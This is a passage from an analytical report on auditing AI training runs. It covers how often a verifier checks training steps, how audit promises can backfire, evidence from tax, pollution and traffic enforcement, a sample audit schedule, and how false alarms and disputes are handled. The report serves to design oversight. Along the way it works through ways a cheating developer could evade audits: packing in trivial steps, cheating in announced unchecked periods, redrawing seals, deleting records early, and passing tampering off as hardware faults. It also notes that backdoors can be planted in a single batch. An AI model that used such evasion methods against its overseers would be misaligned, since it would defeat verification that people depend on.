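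The verifier now announces that it will check at least 0.5% of the steps. If the prover takes 0.5% as the actual rate, its expected payoff from cheating rises from a loss of 0.2 times the gain to a profit of 0.5 times the gain (own calculation), so it cheats when it would otherwise have complied.

A prover that takes the announcement literally reacts in the opposite way. It reasons that a minimum of 0.5% rules out two facilities, so there must be 22, and the risk is 2.2%. More generally, learning only that the rate is above some minimum can never lower a prover's estimate of the rate.

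Yet a prover may have good reason to assume that the actual audit rate is close to the announced minimum. A verifier with 22 facilities could have promised 2%, so a promise of 0.5% suggests that it has far fewer. Public bodies also tend to treat a minimum as a target. Announcing a minimum therefore risks backfiring whenever the promised rate is below the threshold, but not when it is above.

If the draws are public during the run, the prover can estimate the rate from them. In the first 1,000 steps, it would see about five draws at a rate of 0.5% and about 22 at 2.2% (own calculation). The verifier can therefore keep the rate vague for long only if it makes its draws after the run.

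Whether vagueness helps depends partly on how the prover feels about uncertainty. Calford and DeAngelo (2020), in *Ambiguity & Enforcement*, conclude from a theoretical model that police who want to minimise crime should hide how they divide their resources if offenders dislike uncertainty, and reveal it if offenders like uncertainty. Jelnov and Klunover (2021), in *Speed limits*, cite a laboratory experiment on speeding in which uncertainty about enforcement significantly reduced violations. Nobody knows whether a large AI developer would like or dislike uncertainty.

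Tax authorities have tested what happens when they reveal real audit rates. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2021) worked with Uruguay's tax authority, which sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some letters contained only general information. Others added the chance of an audit within three years and the usual penalty, both calculated from random samples of similar firms. Because the samples were small, similar firms could be given different chances of an audit, such as 8% and 15%.

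In a survey months later, firms that had received the statistics estimated a lower chance of an audit than firms that hadn't. Yet they paid about 7% more tax over the following year, when weighing costs and benefits should have led them to evade more. The size of the stated probability made no difference, even in a separate group of firms that the tax authority told they had either a 25% or a 50% chance of an audit. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the mention of audits frightened the owners, who then ignored the numbers.

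This suggests that announcing a low rate may do little harm among small firms, but it is weak evidence about a prover whose staff can calculate the chance of detection. The finding may not generalize, even among ordinary firms. In a payroll tax experiment in Bulgaria, Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) found that such neglect of probabilities played only a minor role.

### When the verifier has met its quota

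A promise may instead specify a number of checks per period, such as at least ten a month. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps takes 90 days, and a verifier with one facility checks it live, starting on the first of each month. At D = 1,000, the verifier finishes the tenth check after nine days. If it then turns to other work, the prover can cheat without risk for the remaining 21 days, or about 23,000 steps (own calculation).

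Von Stengel's result on inspector leadership has the same weakness. Even if the inspector announces the schedule, once it has no inspections left, the inspectee violates in every remaining period until it has committed all the violations it planned.

Saying that ten is only a minimum and that checks may continue helps the verifier only if the prover believes it. If the prover thinks there is a 10% chance that the verifier will continue at the same pace, its risk at each step falls from 0.1% to 0.01% after the tenth check (own calculation). An agency that has to report how many checks it did, and has other developers to inspect, has a clear reason to stop at ten. If the agency postpones its checks instead, everyone knows it will be busy in the last nine days of the month.

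A quota of one audited step per sealed block avoids this problem, as explained earlier. A verifier that can't rely on sealed records should promise a probability of auditing each step, without promising a total number of audits.

### When the promise exceeds the verifier's capacity

A verifier with one facility might promise to check 0.15% of the steps because 0.1% sounds too low. At D = 1,000, the load is 1.5, and the queue grows throughout the run. In a run of 100,000 steps, about 150 would be drawn for checking, and roughly 50 of those would still be waiting at the end. If the run took 90 days, checking them would take another 45 (own calculation). The verifier would then have to delay the model's release, drop some of the checks or make each one less thorough.

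Such promises are common. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law requires inspectors to visit large and medium-sized factories in the most polluting industries every 90 days, and small ones once a year. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reports that inspectors came only about half as often. Staff shortages were one cause, since many of India's state pollution boards left a quarter or more of their approved positions unfilled. A factory owner who relied on the legal minimum would have greatly overestimated the risk of inspection, but owners could learn from experience how rarely inspectors came.

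Making each check less thorough may be the worst way to keep a promised minimum audit rate. *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (Heyes, 1994) models a firm that can spend money either on preventing pollution or on making its violations harder to find. Heyes gives the example of a firm that buys more land so that inspectors who have to measure from outside the fence are farther from the source.

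More frequent inspections give a firm a reason to spend more on both preventing violations and hiding them. But the better the firm hides its violations, the less it gains from preventing them, so if hiding is cheap enough, more frequent inspections lead to more pollution. Heavier fines can have the same effect. More thorough inspections make hiding less effective, so the firm spends less on hiding and more on prevention.

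In a training audit, a verifier could double its number of checks by recomputing only half of each step. If it chooses the half at random, and each violation affects only one half, it gains nothing, because it checks twice as many steps but misses half the violations in them. If it always recomputes the same half, a prover that knows this will cheat in the other half (own calculation).

The promised rate should therefore leave room for slow checks. Suppose the verifier expects D to be 1,000 but thinks it could rise to 1,500 if the prover delivers records slowly or machines fail. To keep the load at or below 0.8 even then, the verifier should promise to check no more than 0.053% of the steps, instead of the 0.08% it could manage if D stayed at 1,000 (own calculation). It can still check more when it has time.

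### When random checks replace better-chosen ones

A minimum that applies to everyone uses up inspections that an experienced inspector might have spent on the worst offenders. To study the effects of such a minimum, Duflo and colleagues gave Gujarat's regulator the resources to meet it. Between 2009 and 2011, the regulator guaranteed at least one inspection a year to 481 of 960 highly polluting factories. Extra teams visited these factories in random order, up to four times a year, while the regulator's other teams kept choosing their own targets.

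Inspections rose to 3.24 a year, compared with 1.40 at the other factories, and citations for breaking pollution limits more than doubled. Independent surveyors then measured emissions. About 61% of their readings at the other factories were within the limits. The extra inspections raised this share by 3.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

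One explanation is that the regulator reserved closures and other expensive punishments mainly for factories that exceeded a limit at least fivefold, so extra inspections gave a factory slightly over the limit little more to fear. In the first year, inspectors found 35 factories above the fivefold mark in the group with extra inspections and 33 in the other group, so the regulator apparently already knew where most of them were.

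Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) modeled how the regulator chose which factories to inspect. Half of the factories received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. By that estimate, replacing a chosen inspection with a random one would lose two thirds of its effect on pollution.

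The experiment didn't test this replacement directly, because the random inspections were added to the regulator's own and displaced almost none of them. It also didn't test an announcement, because nobody told the factories that inspections would increase, although their managers noticed some of the change.

A verifier also probably couldn't choose training steps as well as the regulator chose factories. The prover writes the records that make a step look suspicious or ordinary, while a factory that has polluted heavily for years can't easily pass for a clean one. The Gujarat results are more relevant to choosing among developers, since a verifier may know that one of them has misreported before.

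In the earlier example of a single run with 100,000 steps, 1,000 violations and 100 checks, raising the uniform floor from 50 checks to 80 lowers the chance of detection from 92% to 80% if the warning signs work, but raises it from 39% to 55% if the prover evades them (own calculation). This is worthwhile for a verifier that fears a strategic prover. A verifier that mainly expects software faults and careless cheating would do better to promise less, or to ask for a separate budget for the promised checks, like the one the regulator in Gujarat had.

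### When the prover adds trivial steps

The effect of promising to check a share of the steps depends on what counts as a step. Heyes describes "sanitised areas" in factories that have no function except to look clean to inspectors. If an inspector examines a few outlets at random, a firm with one illegal outlet can reduce its risk of getting caught by building more legal ones.

A prover could do the same by adding steps with tiny batches, or with a learning rate so low that the weights hardly change. Suppose it adds 100,000 trivial steps to a run of 100,000 ordinary ones. If the verifier does 100 checks in total, the chance of selecting any given step falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. The chance of catching a prover that cheats in 1,000 ordinary steps falls from 63% to 39% (own calculation).

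If the verifier has promised a share of 0.1%, each step's chance of being checked stays the same, but the number of checks rises from 100 to 200. A trivial step can take nearly as long to check as any other, because the replay may still have to start from an earlier checkpoint. In that case, one facility would have to do 200 checks in little more than the time it needs for 100. If the verifier had promised only an overall share and could choose the steps itself, it would be most tempted to meet the target by checking the quickest steps, which would leave most of the real training unexamined.

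The prover can also put more work into fewer steps. A step with ten times the usual batch contains ten times as much data but faces the same 0.1% risk. A prover that wants to train on undeclared data could put it in a few very large steps, unless someone limits their size.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of steps, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule before training starts, as Xia and colleagues do with their registered specification. Any departure from the plan is then itself a violation. Developers sometimes have good reasons to change these settings during a run, so the agreement could instead make each step's chance of selection proportional to the amount of data or computation it uses. A step with a hundredth of the usual batch would then have a hundredth of the usual chance, and adding such steps would gain the prover almost nothing.

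### Announcing where the checks will be

A verifier that can't afford the threshold rate everywhere might concentrate its checks on part of the run and announce which part. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, shows when this helps. In his model, drivers gain V from speeding on a mile of road and pay a fine K if they meet the police there. G police officers patrol Z miles. If nobody knows where they are, the expected fine per mile is KG/Z. Drivers speed everywhere if that is less than V. If the police announce their locations, drivers at least slow down there, provided that K is greater than V. Announcing is therefore better when

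KG/Z < V < K

and secrecy is better when there are enough police to make KG/Z greater than V.

Suppose the threshold for deterrence is 1% and the verifier can check 0.5% of the steps. Spreading the checks evenly deters no cheating, but announcing a rate of 1%, or slightly more, for half of the steps and zero for the rest deters cheating in that half. Police sometimes do something similar. Before the weekend of 4 July 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced on television that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

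The argument assumes that drivers don't respond by moving to another road. But a prover that wants to cheat in 1,000 steps can choose them all from the unchecked half. The announcement then prevents no cheating and removes the prover's risk of being caught.

It also matters that Lazear's drivers pay a separate fine for each mile, whereas one failed check may end a whole training run. Even a low audit rate therefore discourages a prover from cheating very often. Suppose the prover gains 1 from each violating step, but loses all its gains plus another 99 if it fails a check. If checks are spread evenly at a rate of 0.5%, the prover does best by cheating in about 100 steps, for an expected gain of about 22. If the verifier announces that half of a 100,000-step run is free of checks, the prover can cheat in those 50,000 steps and gain 50,000 without risk (own calculation).

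Concentrating checks on one group works better when the targets are people or companies that can't switch groups. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives the example of a town of 100 people. Fifty always obey the law, and the other fifty break it unless they are certain the police will catch them. Half the town has brown eyes and half has blue, and eye colour is unrelated to crime. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain of being checked, and 50 people commit crimes. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only 25 do. This works because everyone knows which group they belong to and can't switch.

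Eeckhout and colleagues use this to explain why Belgian police announced some of their radar controls in advance. They studied controls of 6.5 million cars in East Flanders from 2000 to 2003. The announced controls rotated among roads and times without any clear relation to how fast people drove there. They compared drivers inside and outside the announced controls and estimated that the lives saved by additional enforcement would be worth about as much as the enforcement would cost.

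A verifier overseeing ten developers could use a public lottery to choose five to audit at the threshold rate and exempt the rest. That would deter five developers instead of none, unless an audited developer paid an exempt one to do its secret training. It would be a poor way to prevent the training of dangerous models, because the five exempt developers would know they could train one without being audited.

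A subtler method is to reveal only part of what the verifier knows. Hernández and Neeman (2022), in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, consider a driver who parks illegally unless the chance of a fine is at least one third, in a city where an inspector is nearby only a quarter of the time. The city commits to displaying a "high" warning whenever an inspector is near, and also two thirds of the time when none is. A driver who sees the warning knows that the chance of a fine is

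(1/4) / (1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3) = 1/3

which is just enough for deterrence. The warning appears three quarters of the time, so the city deters illegal parking three quarters of the time without hiring anyone. In the remaining quarter, the driver knows that there is no inspector nearby and parks illegally.

The method depends on the city keeping to its policy, since drivers would stop believing a warning that appeared more often than promised. It also depends on drivers needing to park now. With a threshold of 1% and a budget of 0.5%, a verifier could issue such warnings for half the blocks in a training run (own calculation). But a prover, unlike a driver who needs to park now, can do its honest training while the warning is on and cheat when it is off.

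Hernández, Neeman and Zultan (2023), in *Deterrence of Unwanted Behavior*, tested concentration in a laboratory experiment with 250 participants. In each round, a participant could take a safe payment or break a rule for a chance of a larger one. Participants couldn't choose when they would face a high risk of a penalty. In half of the rounds, the chance of a penalty was always 60%. In the other half, a red circle meant that a penalty was certain and a blue circle meant that the chance was 1 in 12, so the average chance was almost 60%.

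Concentration reduced violations from 59% of choices to about 43% when breaking the rule was very tempting, but raised them from 12% to about 20% when the temptation was weak (own calculation from the paper's regression). With weak temptation, a steady risk of 60% was already enough to deter most participants, and the blue circle showed them when that risk was absent. If most AI developers would comply anyway, announcing where the checks are would probably do more harm than good, even if none of them could move their cheating to unchecked places.

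### A promise that works

It is safer to promise every sealed record a minimum probability of selection, whatever it contains and however many checks the verifier has already done. With one facility and D = 1,000, the verifier could promise 0.08% for each record and select each one independently, which keeps the load at 0.8. If the prover can store long blocks, or keep a waiting record while each block runs, the verifier could promise 0.1% by selecting one step from every 1,000. In both cases, the probability should apply to steps of a registered size or increase with the amount of work in the step.

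The verifier can then say which violations the promise deters. If the prover's loss is nine times its gain, a rate of 0.08% is enough to deter any violation that needs at least 132 steps (own calculation). For shorter violations the promised rate is too low, however the promise is worded, and the verifier would need more facilities or heavier penalties to deter them. The verifier can also run checks based on warning signs, but only in addition to the promised ones.

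Outsiders should judge whether the verifier kept its promise by how it drew the steps, not by how many it drew, because the number varies by chance. At a rate of 0.08%, a run of 100,000 steps would usually produce between 62 and 98 draws (own calculation), so a run with only 65 is consistent with the promise. If the draws come from a beacon, anyone with the list of sealed records can recompute them and confirm that the verifier left none out.

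## What would a full audit schedule for one training run look like?

This example uses a 90-day run of 100,000 steps that trains a model with 405 billion weights. Each step takes about 78 seconds. The verifier has one replay facility with D = 1,000, so checking one step takes 21.6 hours. The verifier has promised that every step has a 0.1% chance of selection. The following schedule gives every step that chance by checking one step from each block of 1,000.

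1. Before training, the two sides register the starting weights, the dataset, the batch sizes, the learning-rate schedule and the software. They also register the rule for draws, the deadlines for handing over records, the penalty and the procedure for investigating a mismatch.
2. After every step, the prover hashes the step's record, which contains the full training state before the step, the batch, the reported values and a hash of the resulting state. Each hash includes the previous one, which fixes their order.
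3. Every 50 steps, or about every 65 minutes, the prover publishes one Merkle root for the group's records and can no longer change them.
4. The next beacon number determines whether this group supplies the block's waiting record. The m-th group does so with probability 1/m, and the number then picks one of its 50 steps. The new record replaces the old one.
5. The prover deletes the group's other records. It keeps two copies of the waiting record and of the record under check, plus one full checkpoint from each block in case of an investigation.
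6. After 20 groups, the verifier takes the waiting record and recomputes that step while the prover trains the next block.
7. If the results match, the verifier publishes this and the prover may delete the record. If they don't match, or the prover misses the deadline for handing over the record, an investigation begins. The next block's check goes ahead regardless.
8. After the last step, the prover publishes a hash of the finished model, which must match the last sealed state. The final check ends 21.6 hours later. The prover may release the model once the verifier has published all 100 results and closed every investigation without finding a violation.

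The prover needs about 420 terabytes of storage for full states awaiting a draw or a check, and by the end of the run another 405 terabytes for the checkpoints (own calculation).

Hashing the full state after every step also takes time. *OPEN-1B* did this throughout a run of about four weeks. The hashing took around six seconds per step and reduced training speed by 22%, though *OPEN-1B* expects that hashing on the GPUs would remove nearly all of this slowdown.

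Long runs sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint after a fault, and the abandoned steps must stay eligible for checking. Otherwise, a prover who saw that the verifier had selected one of its violations for checking could report a fault, go back and retrain that step honestly. The repeated steps get new numbers and add to the length of the run.

### What the schedule catches

The table assumes the prover spreads its violations evenly over the blocks. The last column shows how large the prover's loss must be, as a multiple of its gain, to deter the violation (own calculation).

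| Violating steps | Per block | Chance of detection | Loss needed, relative to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In one block only | 0.1% | 999 |
| 100 | 1 | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 63% | 0.58 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 95% | 0.05 |

The prover does best by spreading its violations evenly across blocks. The verifier misses a block with k violations with probability 1 − k/1,000. The chance of missing every block is the product of these probabilities, which for a given total is largest when every block has the same k. Putting 500 violations in each of six blocks instead raises the chance of detection from 95% to 98%, and filling three whole blocks makes detection certain (own calculation).

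### Adding a second facility

A second facility of the same size can do another 100 checks, which the verifier can use for more random draws or for steps with warning signs. The next table shows the chance of catching 1,000 evenly spread violations. As before, the high-anomaly group contains 15% of the steps and, if the signal works, 60% of the violations (own calculation).

| Use of the second facility | Signal works | Prover evades the signal |
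|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 63% |
| Random checks | 87% | 87% |
| Targeted checks | 99% | 63% |

If the prover evades the signal, targeted checks add nothing, while random checks would have added 24 percentage points. As with the uniform floor, the verifier should target the extra checks only if the random ones already deter the violations it cares about.

Targeting is also harder during a run than after it. Xia and colleagues ranked each step against the whole finished run. Under this schedule the prover deletes most records within a couple of hours, so the verifier would have to score each group of 50 steps as it arrived, comparing it only with earlier steps. Nobody has tested how well that works.

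A more dependable use for the second facility is repeating failed checks and running investigations, so that the random checks never have to stop.

### When an honest step fails its check

If an honest prover has a 1% chance of failing each check, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Rare violations require heavy penalties, so false alarms would be very costly for honest provers. Suppose a prover could gain $1 million by cheating in one step, and deterring this requires a $999 million penalty. If every mismatch triggered that penalty automatically, an honest prover would expect to lose $633 million (own calculation). Cheating would still be no better than honesty, since false alarms would affect honest and cheating provers equally, but no honest developer would accept the terms.

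*OVIG* sets the provider's deposit on the assumption that an honest provider has a 0.5% chance of failing the whole audit. For an audit of 25 intervals, one of the set-ups it recommends, an honest provider's chance of failing each interval would have to be about 0.02% (own calculation). In most of its tests with the final tolerance, honest intervals failed at most 0.1% of the time. The rate reached 1.1% when the verifier applied a tolerance derived from training on mathematics problems to a different dataset. At that rate, an honest provider would fail a 25-interval audit 24% of the time (own calculation).

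Exact replay avoids false alarms from rounding if both sides use compatible set-ups. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical outputs whenever the chip model, software, number format and division of work among chips were the same. The researchers also reproduced results without identical hardware by emulating several types of NVIDIA chip in software. These tests covered running a model, not training one. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps without a mismatch, but that result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.14% per check, or up to a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks (own calculation).

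Defective hardware remains a problem even with exact replay. In silent data corruption, a chip gives a wrong result without any error message. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

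At Meta's rate, a 90-day run would have ten such events. The verifier would have a 1% chance of drawing a spoiled step if each event spoiled only one, but would be certain to draw one if a defective machine spoiled every step for a week (own calculation). Ma and colleagues studied 15 faulty machines and found that errors often came in bursts, with long periods of correct results in between, so the true chance is probably between these extremes.

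*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what typically causes false alarms. But testing alone can't establish that false alarms are rare enough. To keep the risk of a false alarm over 100 checks to 1%, the rate per check must be about 0.01%, and being 95% confident of that rate would take about 30,000 trial checks without a false alarm. At 21.6 hours per check, one facility would need 74 years (own calculation). The trials would therefore have to use much smaller models, which might not reveal the faults of a large cluster.

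### Repeat checks and missed violations

After a mismatch, the verifier should repeat the check on a different machine. If its own equipment makes random errors in 1% of checks, two wrong results in a row occur in 0.01%, and the risk of at least one false alarm over 100 checks falls from 63% to 1% (own calculation). Two random faults would also hardly ever produce the same wrong bits. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to protect training itself. It computes one vulnerable part of the model twice and treats any difference as a fault, because a temporary fault is unlikely to affect both attempts in the same way. The second check needs different hardware because a permanently defective machine might repeat its error.

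Repeating a failed check doesn't help if the tolerance is wrong, because the second check will probably fail for the same reason. It also doesn't help if the prover's machine made the error, because the sealed record is then wrong and no correct check will match it.

Checks can also miss violations. If each check misses one violation in ten at random, the chance of catching at least one of 3,000 violations falls only from 95.2% to 93.5%. If the verifier repeats every failed check and clears the prover when the repeat passes, the chance falls to 91.5% (own calculation). A third check should decide the result when the first two disagree.

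A blind spot that the prover knows about is far worse. *OVIG* detects only cheating that visibly changes the gradients, and it doesn't cover direct tampering with the optimizer's memory. Tolerances can leave gaps too. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) checks the outputs of neural networks run on someone else's hardware. When it allowed the largest theoretically possible rounding error, up to 2.4% of attacks on an 8-billion-weight language model succeeded, but none did under tighter limits based on measured errors.

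### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

The prover may still insist that its record is correct after the repeat check confirms the mismatch. A neutral referee could then recompute the step, but would need a large facility that both sides trust. Optimistic verification, in which a result stands unless someone challenges it, can settle the dispute with fewer resources.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an early version for neural networks. An auditor retrains the entire model and, like the trainer, builds a Merkle tree of its checkpoints. If the roots differ, the auditor and trainer compare hashes further down the trees, halving the range each time, until they find the first checkpoint that differs. A judge then needs to examine only the training just before that checkpoint, and can penalise the trainer for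 cheating or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer who refuses to reveal part of its tree fails the audit. The largest model tested had 117 million weights, so full retraining was practical.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) continues the search inside the training step. A client gives the same job to at least two trainers. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step on which they disagree, then the first operation in that step, such as one matrix multiplication, where they report the same inputs but different outputs. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The client is sure to get the correct result if at least one trainer is honest and the same computation gives bit-for-bit identical results on all the machines.

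The audit schedule has no second trainer, but the verifier's facility can serve as one for the drawn step. Both sides start from the same sealed state, so they can skip the search for the step. The prover reruns the step and hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation. If its new result agrees with the verifier's, the sealed record was wrong and only the cause is left to dispute. If the rerun reproduces the sealed result, the two sides search for the first operation on which they differ by repeatedly halving the range, which takes 17 rounds for 100,000 operations (own calculation). Several small, independently built computers can then recompute that operation.

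If the two sides disagree about an input, such as the batch of data, the referee can settle it by checking which version matches the registered hashes, without recomputing anything.

| Design | Who repeats the work | What the referee decides | How it handles rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | An auditor retrains the model | The training between two checkpoints | Trainer records how it rounded |
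| Arun and colleagues | Another trainer does the same job | One operation | Fixed order of additions |
| Yao and colleagues | A challenger reruns the model | One operation | Measured tolerances |

Yao and colleagues' method would suit a verifier that can't achieve exact replay. The challenger looks for the first part of the computation that differs by more than the measured tolerance, and the search continues within that part. A party that misses a deadline loses the round, and the provider's deposit stays frozen throughout the dispute. Either a theoretical limit on rounding errors or a committee vote then settles the dispute. The measured tolerances caused no false alarms in tests on four models, but none of the tests covered training.

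### Was it cheating or a fault?

These methods show whose arithmetic was wrong, but not whether the cause was cheating or a broken chip. The size of the error provides some evidence. On the machines that Ma and colleagues tested, faults changed a step's gradient by at most about 5% of its size, whereas training on a different batch would usually change it much more. But the prover could make its tampering small enough to look like a fault.

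The investigators should therefore ask which machine carried out the disputed operation and test it. The result won't be conclusive, because a faulty machine can pass the test and a cheating prover could keep a faulty machine to blame. Three of the 15 known faulty machines made no errors in one of the experiments. The investigators should then check more steps from the same period. The prover can rebuild the records of those steps from the block's saved checkpoint, and each record must match its old hash. Errors confined to one machine's share of the work suggest a hardware fault, while undeclared data in several steps would be hard to explain as a hardware fault.

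The two sides need to agree beforehand how to handle the cases that remain unclear. They could excuse one unexplained mismatch per run. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this would reduce an honest prover's risk of failing from 63% to 26%, but also the chance of catching 3,000 violations from 95% to 81% (own calculation). If exact replay and repeat checks have already made false alarms rare, the agreement shouldn't include this allowance.

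Reserving capacity for the random checks also keeps the prover from exploiting a false alarm, because the next block still gets its own check. In Rothenstein and Zamir's inspection game, the inspector has only one inspection before the end of the period, so an operator who sees a false alarm starts violating at once.

### What happens if the assumptions fail?

The schedule depends on the prover keeping its records until the draw. Suppose the prover must store only the latest 100 steps, and each beacon number arrives 75 steps after the seal instead of immediately. By then the prover has deleted the first 25 of the 50 records in each group, so it can cheat in half of the run without being caught (own calculation). The rule should forbid deleting records before the draw arrives, even if training must pause when storage is full.

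Small flaws in the randomness can do as much damage. Suppose the prover can't predict the draws but can redraw once per block, for instance by preparing two versions of a seal. With 30 violations in each block, the audit catches it in a given block only if both draws select a violation, a probability of 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. Over the whole run, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 9% (own calculation).

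If the verifier draws with a secret number instead of a beacon, a separate secret for each block limits the damage from a leak. The verifier could also combine its secret with the beacon number, so the prover would have to learn or control both. The verifier would then need a deadline for revealing each secret, because it could otherwise hold back draws it didn't like.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that penalties matter only if someone can collect them, and they have not tested a system for doing so. If the prover stands to lose ten times its gain, the schedule deters any violation that needs at least 96 steps. This minimum rises to 691 steps if the prover can lose only as much as it gains, and to about 2,370 if it can lose only a tenth of its gain (own calculation).

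For one fine-tuning job, *OVIG* calculates a deposit of about $2,436 if the committee audits 1% of the intervals, and $256 if it audits 10%. If the parties are states, there may be nobody to hold a deposit, in which case the verifier would have to rely more on preventing the model's release.

The schedule offers almost no protection against an attack that needs only one training step. *OPEN-1B* cites research showing that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, and these could fit into one batch. To be sure of finding that step by replay, auditors would have to check every step, which would take 1,000 facilities like the one assumed here.

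*OPEN-1B* aims to have many volunteers cover the whole run between them. This is more realistic for a public model with 1.6 billion weights, whose training steps anyone can replay on ordinary hardware. The volunteers would still need to divide up the steps, because covering all 100,000 by picking at random would take about 1.2 million checks (own calculation).

Finally, D could be 10,000 instead of 1,000. This is quite possible, since the estimates by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues imply a D of about 26,000 for a sampled proof of a full step. With blocks of 10,000 steps, the verifier could do only ten checks. If the run contained 3,000 violations, the probability of catching at least one would be 26% instead of 95%. The run would have to contain nearly 26,000 violations, a quarter of its steps, for that probability to return to 95%. The release would have to wait nine days for the last check.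 If the verifier kept drawing one step per 1,000, it would finish the last check more than two years after training ended (own calculation).
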